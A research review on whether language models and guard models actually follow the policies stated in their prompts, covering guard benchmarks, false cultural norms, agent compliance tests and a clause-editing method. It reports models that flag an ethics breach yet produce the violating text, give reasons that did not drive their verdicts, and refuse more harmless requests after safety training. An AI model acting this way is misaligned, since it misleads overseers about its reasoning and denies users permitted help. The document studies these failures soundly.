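Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to its highest setting increased its average score across four exact and near-match measures by 14.5 points under fictional frameworks and by 5.5 points with exceptions, but hardly changed it with independent rules. The researchers also ran Claude Opus 4.7 on a sample of 900 cases inside Claude Code, software that lets a model work through a task in steps and check its results. Its exact score with exceptions rose from 33.3 to 41.1 per cent. Under fictional frameworks, its exact score rose by only one point, although near matches became more common.

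### Matching a phrase and missing a condition

Decisive rules caused most of the errors, often more than 90 per cent, which means that the models usually recognised when a rule merely shared the conversation's topic. A model that listed every rule on the right topic would have made many false alarms, because distractors make up just over half of the rules in the simplest policies.

Their mistakes on decisive rules look more like fragment matching. In one case, a rule forbade the chatbot to suggest that an AI could earn co-authorship by writing a lot of text. The chatbot had said "some might argue it deserves credit", but added that most academic guidelines rule out AI co-authors. GPT-5.5 reported a violation, citing the remark about credit and ignoring the rejection that followed. Zhang and colleagues attributed 54 per cent of the decisive-rule errors they sampled from GPT-5.5 to matching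 a cue without checking the rule's condition.

When GPT-5.5 listed a distractor, it had most often dropped a qualifier. For example, one rule prohibited giving exact deletion deadlines for biometric data, and GPT-5.5 counted the chatbot's suggestion to delete the data "after the event, perhaps" as a deadline. It also sometimes applied an exception because one message seemed to fit, although other messages showed that the exception's conditions were not met.

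The researchers inferred these causes from the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the verdict. A better test would be to edit the conversation, removing the remark about credit but keeping the rejection. If GPT-5.5 then stopped reporting the co-authorship violation, the remark must have contributed to the error.

GPT-5.5 also had trouble with conditional rules under the fictional frameworks. It often listed the conditional rule itself as broken, when it should have listed only the rule it modifies. These false alarms rose from 2 per cent of cases under ordinary policies to 26 per cent under fictional ones. In Zhang and colleagues' example, GPT-5.5 handled a conditional rule correctly under the ordinary policy, but listed two conditional rules as violations under the fictional policy for the same conversation. It also correctly listed the rule that both modify,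 so part of its error was in recording the result.

### Why the fictional frameworks are not a pure transfer test

The fictional frameworks resemble the transfer tests psychologists give people, which keep the rule the same but change the symbols. A model can't answer by recalling familiar safety categories, because the definitions exist only in the prompt. But the drop in scores does not measure the effect of novelty alone.

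The fictional policies have more rules than the ordinary policies with exceptions, and over 40 per cent more conditional rules. They are also longer, partly because they include definitions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the ordinary policies with exceptions and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the fictional ones, so the two sets may differ in clarity or style. The rules themselves may also differ, because one item on the researchers' checklist requires each rewritten rule to keep the exact logical meaning of the original, while another requires the new rules to have different triggers and logic. In the start-up case, the chatbot broke seven of the 30 ordinary rules and eight of the 32 fictional ones.

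Just as an experimenter can change only the letters in the six-code policy, researchers could change only the key terms in an ordinary policy with exceptions. They would replace each term with an invented word and define it. A control version would keep the familiar terms but include the same definitions. Both versions would have the same correct answers and nearly the same length, so a difference in scores would be due to the unfamiliar words.

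### Keeping the behaviour and changing the policy

If most conversations that break a rule sound dangerous, a guard can also score well by flagging dangerous-sounding conversations, with little use of the policy. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested for this in *LPG* by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting only the broken rule or rules from the policy. This changes the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" while the conversation stays the same.

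DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict correctly in only 36 per cent of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model with half as many parameters, did so in 64 per cent, and in 82 per cent when it reasoned in writing first. Li and colleagues also shuffled the rules, which should not affect any verdict, but DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7 to 74.2 per cent. With the rules in their original order, it had been the most accurate of the four models in that test. In Quine's terms, its verdicts fitted the policies fairly well without being reliably guided by them. Some of its unchanged verdicts may have been reasonable, because a remaining rule could cover nearly the same behaviour as the deleted one, but that would not explain why the general models did better.

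Monte Hoover and colleagues built DynaGuard together with DynaBench, a test of whether conversations comply with user-written rules. Zhang and colleagues object that many of its rules are general instructions, such as "Never use emojis", rather than safety rules.

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) includes comparisons between policies in the training. Its dataset, AdaptiveSafety, contains 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples, mostly records of AI agents using software tools, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Some groups of examples keep the behaviour the same and change the policy, for example to permit an action that it had prohibited. Others keep the policy the same and change a fact, such as whether the agent had authorisation. A third type only reorders or renumbers the rules, so the guard must find the same violations.

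These contrasts make shortcuts hard to learn. If an agent sends a document and the correct verdict depends on the policy, a model can't reach that verdict from the act of sending alone. Small differences in wording also matter. For example, an agent whose tool fails may have broken a rule against attempting an action but not one against completing it.

| Model | Violations caught, AdaptiveSafety (%) | Compliant cases flagged, AdaptiveSafety (%) | Accuracy, AdaptiveSafety (%) | Accuracy, DynaBench (%) |
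|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 82.2 | 3.2 | 89.5 | 76.8 |
| AdaGuard-4B | 82.6 | 4.0 | 89.3 | 71.8 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 73.0 | 44.8 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.8 | 41.6 | 76.1 | 83.1 |

AdaGuard-8B identified the exact set of broken rules in 77.1 per cent of the AdaptiveSafety cases, compared with 52.7 per cent for GPT-5.2. On DynaBench, GPT-5.2 scored 82.9 per cent and AdaGuard-8B scored 70.7 per cent. AdaGuard and DynaGuard each did better than the other on the test that came with its own training data. AdaGuard has therefore probably learned both to read policies and to apply AdaptiveSafety's standard for what counts as a violation. GPT-5.2's many false alarms on AdaptiveSafety might similarly come from a stricter standard.

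Accuracy on single cases doesn't show how often a guard responds correctly to a change of policy. If the test consisted entirely of pairs with opposite verdicts, AdaGuard-8B must have judged both cases correctly in at least 79 per cent of pairs, but DynaGuard-8B could have done so in as few as 28 per cent. Reporting the percentage of pairs in which both verdicts were correct would remove this uncertainty.

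### False norms and genuine requests

A company can make a returns policy by stating it, so a guard model doesn't need to check whether the policy is real. But a prompt can also make false claims about the world. If it wrongly describes what is polite in Indonesia, an assistant that relies on it will give bad advice.

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Culture Within*, using 9,261 everyday situations in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the cultural guide used in the study, the host should put it aside and open it later. The researchers asked three open models what the host should do, sometimes adding a statement of this norm or its opposite. The table shows how often the models' free-form advice matched the guide.

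| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) | Qwen-3.5-27B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

The models retained what they had learned in training even when the prompt included the false norm. In a sample of 400 situations, the researchers stopped Llama from attending to the words of the false norm while it answered. The share of answers that matched the guide rose from 18.0 to 58.0 per cent, almost the same as when the prompt never included the norm. Blocking attention to the norm in four middle layers produced most of this increase, and eight attention heads accounted for nearly all of the four-layer effect.

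The models' resistance to the norm depended heavily on how the prompt introduced it. When the researchers attributed the norm to "a guide to local customs", all three models resisted it in less than 8 per cent of cases. When the user added "I am not sure this is right", resistance rose to 43.2 per cent for Llama, 59.5 per cent for Gemma and 91.0 per cent for Qwen. The models therefore gave weight to a statement's apparent authority and did little to check the statement against information they had learned in training about the country.

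Arif and colleagues then fine-tuned the models. Training them only on good advice for each country made them even more likely to accept false norms. Adding examples with stated values, true norms and corrected false norms reversed this, and the models resisted false norms equally well in countries they had not seen in training. But this training also led the models to often insist on a custom when the considerate response was to depart from it, such as when a host asks a guest to keep their shoes on.

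| Training for Llama-3.1-8B | Resists a false norm (%) | Follows a genuine request (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 17.3 | 74.9 |
| Advice based on the country alone | 5.7 | 71.9 |
| Values, true norms and corrected false norms added | 85.4 | 25.6 |
| Genuine requests added as well | 82.7 | 100.0 |

After the same training on false norms, Gemma followed 36.0 per cent of requests, down from 83.7, and Qwen followed 21.0 per cent, down from 84.1. What the models had learned generalised to new countries, but it was too broad. In the training examples, every statement that departed from a country's custom was false, so the examples fitted both "correct false claims about customs" and "reject departures from custom". The models behaved as if they had learned the second, broader rule. Testing them on new countries could not reveal the error because both rules give the same answers there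 too.

Adding 4,491 examples of genuine requests fixed the problem in Llama, the only model the researchers tried it on. The retrained model followed all 500 test requests and nearly always mentioned that the usual custom was different. But retraining lowered its resistance to false norms from 80.4 to 66.6 per cent on prompts that named no country. The added requests had a recognisable form and were always genuine, so the model may have learned to obey that form. If so, someone could get a false claim accepted by phrasing it as a request.

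The shop's assistant has to make a similar distinction between requests and claims. It can grant a customer's request to send the refund to a different card if the policy allows it, but it should check a claim such as "your policy gives me 60 days" against the policy. A test should include both, with wording as similar as possible.

### Learning a whole system from the prompt

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,899 tasks that require them to use material supplied in long prompts, for example to decide a court case under the laws of a fictional country. Experts wrote the 500 prompts with material that models were unlikely to have met in training, including the fictional country's legal system, invented games and new product manuals. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks, and the average was 17.2 per cent. When the researchers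 removed the material from the prompts, the one model they tested solved less than 1 per cent, so recall from training explains almost none of the successes.

According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every one of its criteria, and tasks have nearly 17 criteria on average. A model that met each criterion independently 92 per cent of the time would solve about as many tasks as GPT-5.1 did. GPT-5.1's low score is therefore compatible with getting most of each answer right, though the missing part could still decide the outcome of, for example, a court case.

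The models did worst, averaging 11.8 per cent, on tasks such as working out laws from experimental data or simulating complex environments. This fits the earlier evidence that models find it easier to apply a stated rule than to infer one. But Dou and colleagues also found that a large share of failures came from ignoring material in the prompt, including stated rules. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced the benchmark's task requirements to their sources and found that 71.6 per cent were stated explicitly and only 0.4 per cent could not be derived from the prompt. Even so, twelve methods for helping models use long prompts gave only limited improvements over supplying the full text.

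### Agents that have to follow company policy

An AI agent can look up records, change bookings and send money, so it may break a policy through its actions as well as its words. One widely used test, τ²-bench, puts agents in simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the τ²-bench tasks into two types. In the first, the agent must refuse a request because it violates the policy, and in the second, the agent must make the correct change to the company's database. An agent that always refused would fail every task of the second type.

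Checking the final database can still miss violations. In an example from *CXBench* (2026), two agents file the same dispute over an unauthorised bank payment, but only one gives the customer a legally required notice. The database is identical in both cases. *CXBench* therefore scores the process as well as the outcome, in 120 tasks from banking, healthcare and four other regulated fields. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), with 555 tasks, also scores compliance separately from the outcome, so that a successful result cannot mask an improper disclosure.

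Ordinary policies are also weak tests because an agent may comply out of habit. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) used a policy whose order of steps is specific to one company. After a service failure, the agent must check the customer's entitlement, create a ticket and offer a single 30-day extension. It may offer a single 50 per cent credit only if the customer declines the extension. In one scenario, the customer turns down the extension and demands a refund, which tests whether the agent will skip the credit. The agent retrieved the policy in all 30 trials with each of three ways of connecting it to its tools. The main remaining failure was that models sometimes described the extension to the customer without calling the tool that records the offer.

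A company can also use one model to check another's actions as it works. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a verifier that examines each action that would change something, such as a refund, before the agent carries it out. The verifier reads the policy and the whole conversation, then either allows the action or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. Earlier guards received only the proposed action, so they could not tell whether the customer had confirmed it or whether the agent had first offered an alternative. The verifier can catch the agent's mistakes, but its own errors also affect the agent's results. If it flagged compliant actions as often as GPT-5.2 did on AdaptiveSafety, it would block many legitimate refunds.

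The newest models still have trouble with long policies. HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark on the leaderboards that accompany Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests, measures how well agents follow a company handbook of about 100 pages while using the company's tools. ComplexConstraints tests how well models follow instructions that depend on one another or apply only under certain conditions.

| Model | HANDBOOK.md (%) | ComplexConstraints (%) |
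|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.3 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.7 | 67.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.1 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 44.0 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.6 | 70.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 33.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 70.8 |

Gemini 4 Argon came within a point of the best score on ComplexConstraints but was well behind the Claude models on the handbook. A model can evidently be good at conditional instructions and still fail to follow a long policy throughout a task. The overall scores cannot show whether an agent missed the relevant clause, misread it or made an unrelated mistake with a tool. Changing one clause at a time, as Li and colleagues did with guard models, would help separate these causes.

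## Stating a rule and acting on it

When a shop asks its AI assistant why it refused a refund, the assistant may quote the right clause of the returns policy even if that clause didn't decide the case. It could have refused out of habit and found the clause afterwards. It could also apply a clause reliably but describe it badly. Psychologists have argued over the same possibilities in people.

### Asking people to mark the strings

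Arthur Reber held that people's knowledge of a grammar is largely tacit, because his participants could tell grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones but could say little about the rules. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, gave people an easier way to report what they knew. Fifty students studied strings from a finite-state grammar, and 15 others served as untrained controls. Everyone then judged new strings and marked the part of each that made it right or wrong.

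Each mark implies a small rule. If someone accepts a string and marks its opening M, the rule is that strings beginning with M are grammatical. The researchers could therefore compare each person's judgements with the predictions of that person's rules. Judging the standard test strings by their first letters alone gives a score of 66 per cent, so someone who marked only first letters but scored 80 per cent would know something the marks didn't show.

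Dulany and colleagues found no such gap. The reported rules predicted people's judgements "without significant residual". They concluded that each person had put together a set of conscious rules rather than absorbing the grammar unconsciously. Many of the rules were imperfect and each covered few strings, but together they overlapped enough with the real grammar for people's judgements to beat chance.

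Reber, Allen and Regan (1985) criticised this method, arguing that people who have to mark something might judge a string by feel and then guess at a justification. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1985) simulated this possibility in *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment*. They calculated that guessed justifications would fit the judgements as well as the real marks did only about once in 10 billion times. They also argued that people report their rules more accurately while judging than when they try to recall them later.

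The simulation rules out arbitrary guesses, but the marks could still come from the same tacit sense of familiarity as the judgements. Someone may feel that a string is odd, look for the oddest part and only then become aware of that part. Dienes and colleagues note more generally that people can decline to answer an open question but not a forced one, and that it is unclear whether forced answers reveal implicit or explicit knowledge. According to *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, researchers who believed in inaccessible knowledge typically asked people to recall rules, while their critics used tests closer to recognition. The two sides were therefore partly measuring different things. The critics' tests did not settle the matter either, since amnesic patients sorted strings normally while barely recognising isolated fragments.

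We can leave aside the question of consciousness for a language model. The marks are still useful because they let us use a stated reason to make predictions about other cases.

### Applying a rule without being able to state it

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) tested whether models could state simple rules, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", after learning them from examples. Each prompt contained 64 strings of about five words, labelled true or false. The model either labelled a new string or stated the rule. To check that the model had learned the intended rule, the researchers also altered strings in ways the examples had not shown, such as by replacing "cat" with "gato". The table gives the percentages correct on the three rules each model applied best.

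| Model | Labels, ordinary strings | Labels, altered strings | Choosing the rule from two options | Stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93.1 | 100 | 71.9 |
| GPT-3 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 7.3 |
| Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model | 93.8 | 76.1 | 43.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-3 labelled strings almost as well as GPT-4 but could rarely explain how. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 until it labelled both ordinary and altered strings with more than 90 per cent accuracy on ten rules. The fine-tuned model did not state the rule correctly in any of 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations of the other rules, it still never stated the rule correctly for seven of the ten.

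This looks like tacit knowledge, but there are other explanations. Fine-tuning on true-or-false labels may have made GPT-3 worse at answering in sentences. It may also have learned something messier than the intended rule. When the researchers left one kind of alteration out of training, accuracy on it stayed above 90 per cent for all ten rules in one case but for only three in another.

GPT-4's correct statement of the rule is also ambiguous, because the examples were still in the prompt. It could have worked out the rule afresh when asked, whatever it had done when labelling. o3-mini's account of matching whole sentences to examples is ambiguous for the same reason. These models are now old, but a newer model's correct statement would leave the same doubt.

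*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) removed the examples from the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned a model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. The training data included both flips and the probability for half the coins, and only flips for the other half. The model learned to produce suitable flips for 40 coins in the second group, but its stated probabilities had an R² of −0.23 compared with its own flips. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and a negative value means the model would have done better to give the average probability for every coin.

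The researchers then rewarded the model for stating probabilities under which its own flips were more likely. If a coin comes up heads seven times in ten, those flips are about 2.3 times as likely if the probability of heads is 0.7 as if it is 0.5, so "0.7" earns the higher reward. This training raised R² to 0.65. On ten coins not used in training, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. The model's flips therefore contained information that it could learn to report, even though nobody told it the right probabilities for those coins.

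### Making the statement and the behaviour agree

Pres and colleagues applied the same method to refusals. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to describe how it handles each of ten kinds of request, such as those that elicit hate speech. In separate prompts, they gave it actual requests. The same model then scored, from several ethical viewpoints, whether each response complied with the stated rule.

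A mismatch can be corrected from either side. Explanation training changes the stated rule to fit the responses, while behaviour training changes the responses to fit the rule. To test the results, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write requests that the model should refuse according to its rule. They also measured how much the rules helped Gemini predict refusals on other requests:

gain = (accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

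A gain of 0.81 means that the rules eliminated 81 per cent of Gemini's errors, and a negative gain means that they added errors.

| Training | Refuses when its rule predicts refusal (%) | Gain in predicting refusals | Harmful requests that succeed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | −0.09 | 15.0 |
| Explanation | 92 | 0.81 | – |
| Behaviour | 62 | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| Both | 91 | 0.66 | 3.5 |

Before training, Gemini did worse with the model's description of itself than without it. Explanation training fixed this. Behaviour training made the model safer, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 10 per cent. It left the model's rules vague, even though the model scored itself as increasingly consistent. A model's rating of its own consistency is therefore a poor substitute for an outside test.

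A stated rule with a gain of 0.81 describes the model's answers accurately, but it may not guide them. The model answered the requests without the rule in its prompt, and explanation training fitted the rule to those answers. An accurate description still helps someone who needs to predict refusals, but a shop also needs the assistant's behaviour to change when the policy does.

### Seeing the problem and going ahead

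A model can also warn of a problem and still go ahead. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 279 requests that conflict with professional codes of ethics. One kind of request asks for a client statement that combines items the code requires the professional to list separately. Of the 551 answers that gave a warning without refusing, 400 (73 per cent) still included the text that broke the code.

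This is only partial evidence that models state a rule and then break it, because a warning may not state the rule correctly. It does show that a warning is poor evidence of compliance.

More reasoning did not close the gap between stating a rule and acting on it. Two Qwen3.6 models refused about half as many requests with written reasoning switched on. Of the 44 requests they no longer refused, they answered 19 without breaking the code. They broke it but flagged the breach in 21 cases, and broke it without warning in four.

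### Whether the stated reason affects the verdict

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked seven open models to decide legal cases and name the authority behind each verdict. The models named the correct authority in 67 to 100 per cent of answers. The researchers then kept the facts the same and changed the authority, for example by asking whether they violated Article 3 (torture) of the European Convention on Human Rights instead of Article 8 (private life).

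In that comparison, the five main models changed their verdicts in 31 to 59 per cent of cases, compared with 14 to 23 per cent when the researchers only reworded the question. The article therefore seems to have had some effect beyond the wording, though each figure comes from at most 30 cases. An unchanged verdict can also be correct, because the same facts may violate both articles or neither.

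A test on confidentiality contracts avoids this problem by using 12 cases in which the two clauses require opposite answers. Six models changed their verdicts in 50 to 67 per cent of these cases. Ordinary mistakes could produce these rates even if the models rarely ignored the clause. If a model judges each version correctly 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it will give different verdicts 58 per cent of the time, because its verdicts differ only when it gets both versions right or both wrong.

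In US court cases, replacing the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" changed at most 22 per cent of answers, perhaps because the rest of the excerpt contained all the information the model needed. Sadhu and colleagues also tried to determine when the models reached their verdicts by reading the models' internal numbers at the end of each sentence. The verdict never settled before the model first named the authority. But the models usually named it in their opening sentence, as the prompt encouraged, so the method had little chance of detecting an earlier decision.

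A model's written reasoning can also fail to show which evidence affected its answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a test that removed one news article at a time from a forecasting model's prompt. Across 1,303 comparisons, changes in the reasoning correlated only weakly with changes in the forecast (rank correlation 0.215).

Reasoning may hardly matter for some decisions. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that extra reasoning effort did not significantly change most models' judgements about whether a rule applied, though it had modest effects on GPT-OSS and Sonnet. But Qwen3 needed written reasoning to translate well into the invented language of digits. Reasoning is more likely to affect the answer when the model can't reach it in a single step.

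### A marking test for models

An experimenter can combine Dulany's procedure with these experiments. The assistant decides a case and marks the clause that settled it. The experimenter then edits that clause and asks again in a fresh copy of the prompt. Suppose the assistant refuses to refund a final-sale raincoat delivered last week and marks "No refunds on final-sale items". The table shows how three kinds of assistant would respond to each edit. The second kind refuses whenever the request and the policy both contain the words "final sale".

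| Marked clause | Applying the clause | Matching the words "final sale" | Habit from ordinary policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Reworded with the same meaning | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Removed | Refund | Refund | Refuse |
| Reversed ("Final-sale items are refundable") | Refund | Refuse | Refuse |

If the assistant still refuses after the experimenter removes the clause it named, it did not need that clause to refuse. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports an experiment that removed clauses telling eight models to disregard personal stories, and concludes that the models' resistance to such stories probably did not depend on those clauses alone. A habit like this is harmless until the shop adopts a policy that conflicts with it.

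Suppose instead that removing the clause changes the decision but reversing it does not. The assistant may be responding only to the clause's words. Or it may have a strong habit of refusing final-sale requests, which it follows even when the policy contradicts the habit, but not when the policy leaves out final sales. To separate these explanations, the experimenter can replace "final sale" with an invented label, such as "blue-tag", in both the policy and the request. If an assistant has no habits about blue tags and still refuses after the clause is reversed, it is probably matching words.

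Two studies of models as judges show why both edits are necessary. When Anichkov and colleagues replaced the relevant clause with one from another profession's code, their judge withdrew 91 per cent of its 300 findings of a violation. It withdrew only 69 per cent when the replacement came from the same code, partly because some of those clauses also applied. The verdicts clearly depended on the clause, but the study did not test the opposite change, from no violation to violation. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges with safety definitions that departed from what the models had learned in training, and found that they were generally unlikely to change their verdicts. A model may therefore withdraw a finding when the clause supporting it is replaced, yet fail to apply a rule that contradicts its training.

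Rewording a rule without changing its meaning is the control for removing or reversing it. In an example from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a Claude Haiku model changed its verdict from unsafe to safe when "must not" became "is prohibited from". If rewording often changes an assistant's behaviour, then a change after removal or reversal is weak evidence that the assistant acts on the rule, unless such changes are much more common than those after rewording.

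The experimenter also has to work out what each edited policy requires. If the raincoat arrived 45 days ago, the assistant should refuse a refund even without the final-sale clause, because the 30-day limit has passed. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an applicant must be both resident and employed. A mistake about residency can reverse the decision only if the applicant has a job. When either of two clauses is enough for a refusal, the experimenter should remove each one separately and then both together.

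If removing the clause and reversing it each change the decision, but rewording it does not, the clause's meaning probably affected the decision. This doesn't show that marking the clause had any effect, which the experimenter can check by running the same cases without asking for a mark. If the decisions follow the policy only when the assistant marks a clause first, marking is part of how it applies the rule.

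Finally, the experimenter should edit clauses that the assistant did not mark. If removing an unmarked clause changes the decision but removing the marked one does not, the assistant has applied one rule and reported another. The mark should also change when the policy does. In the 45-day case, an assistant that first cited the final-sale clause should cite the 30-day limit once the final-sale clause is removed.
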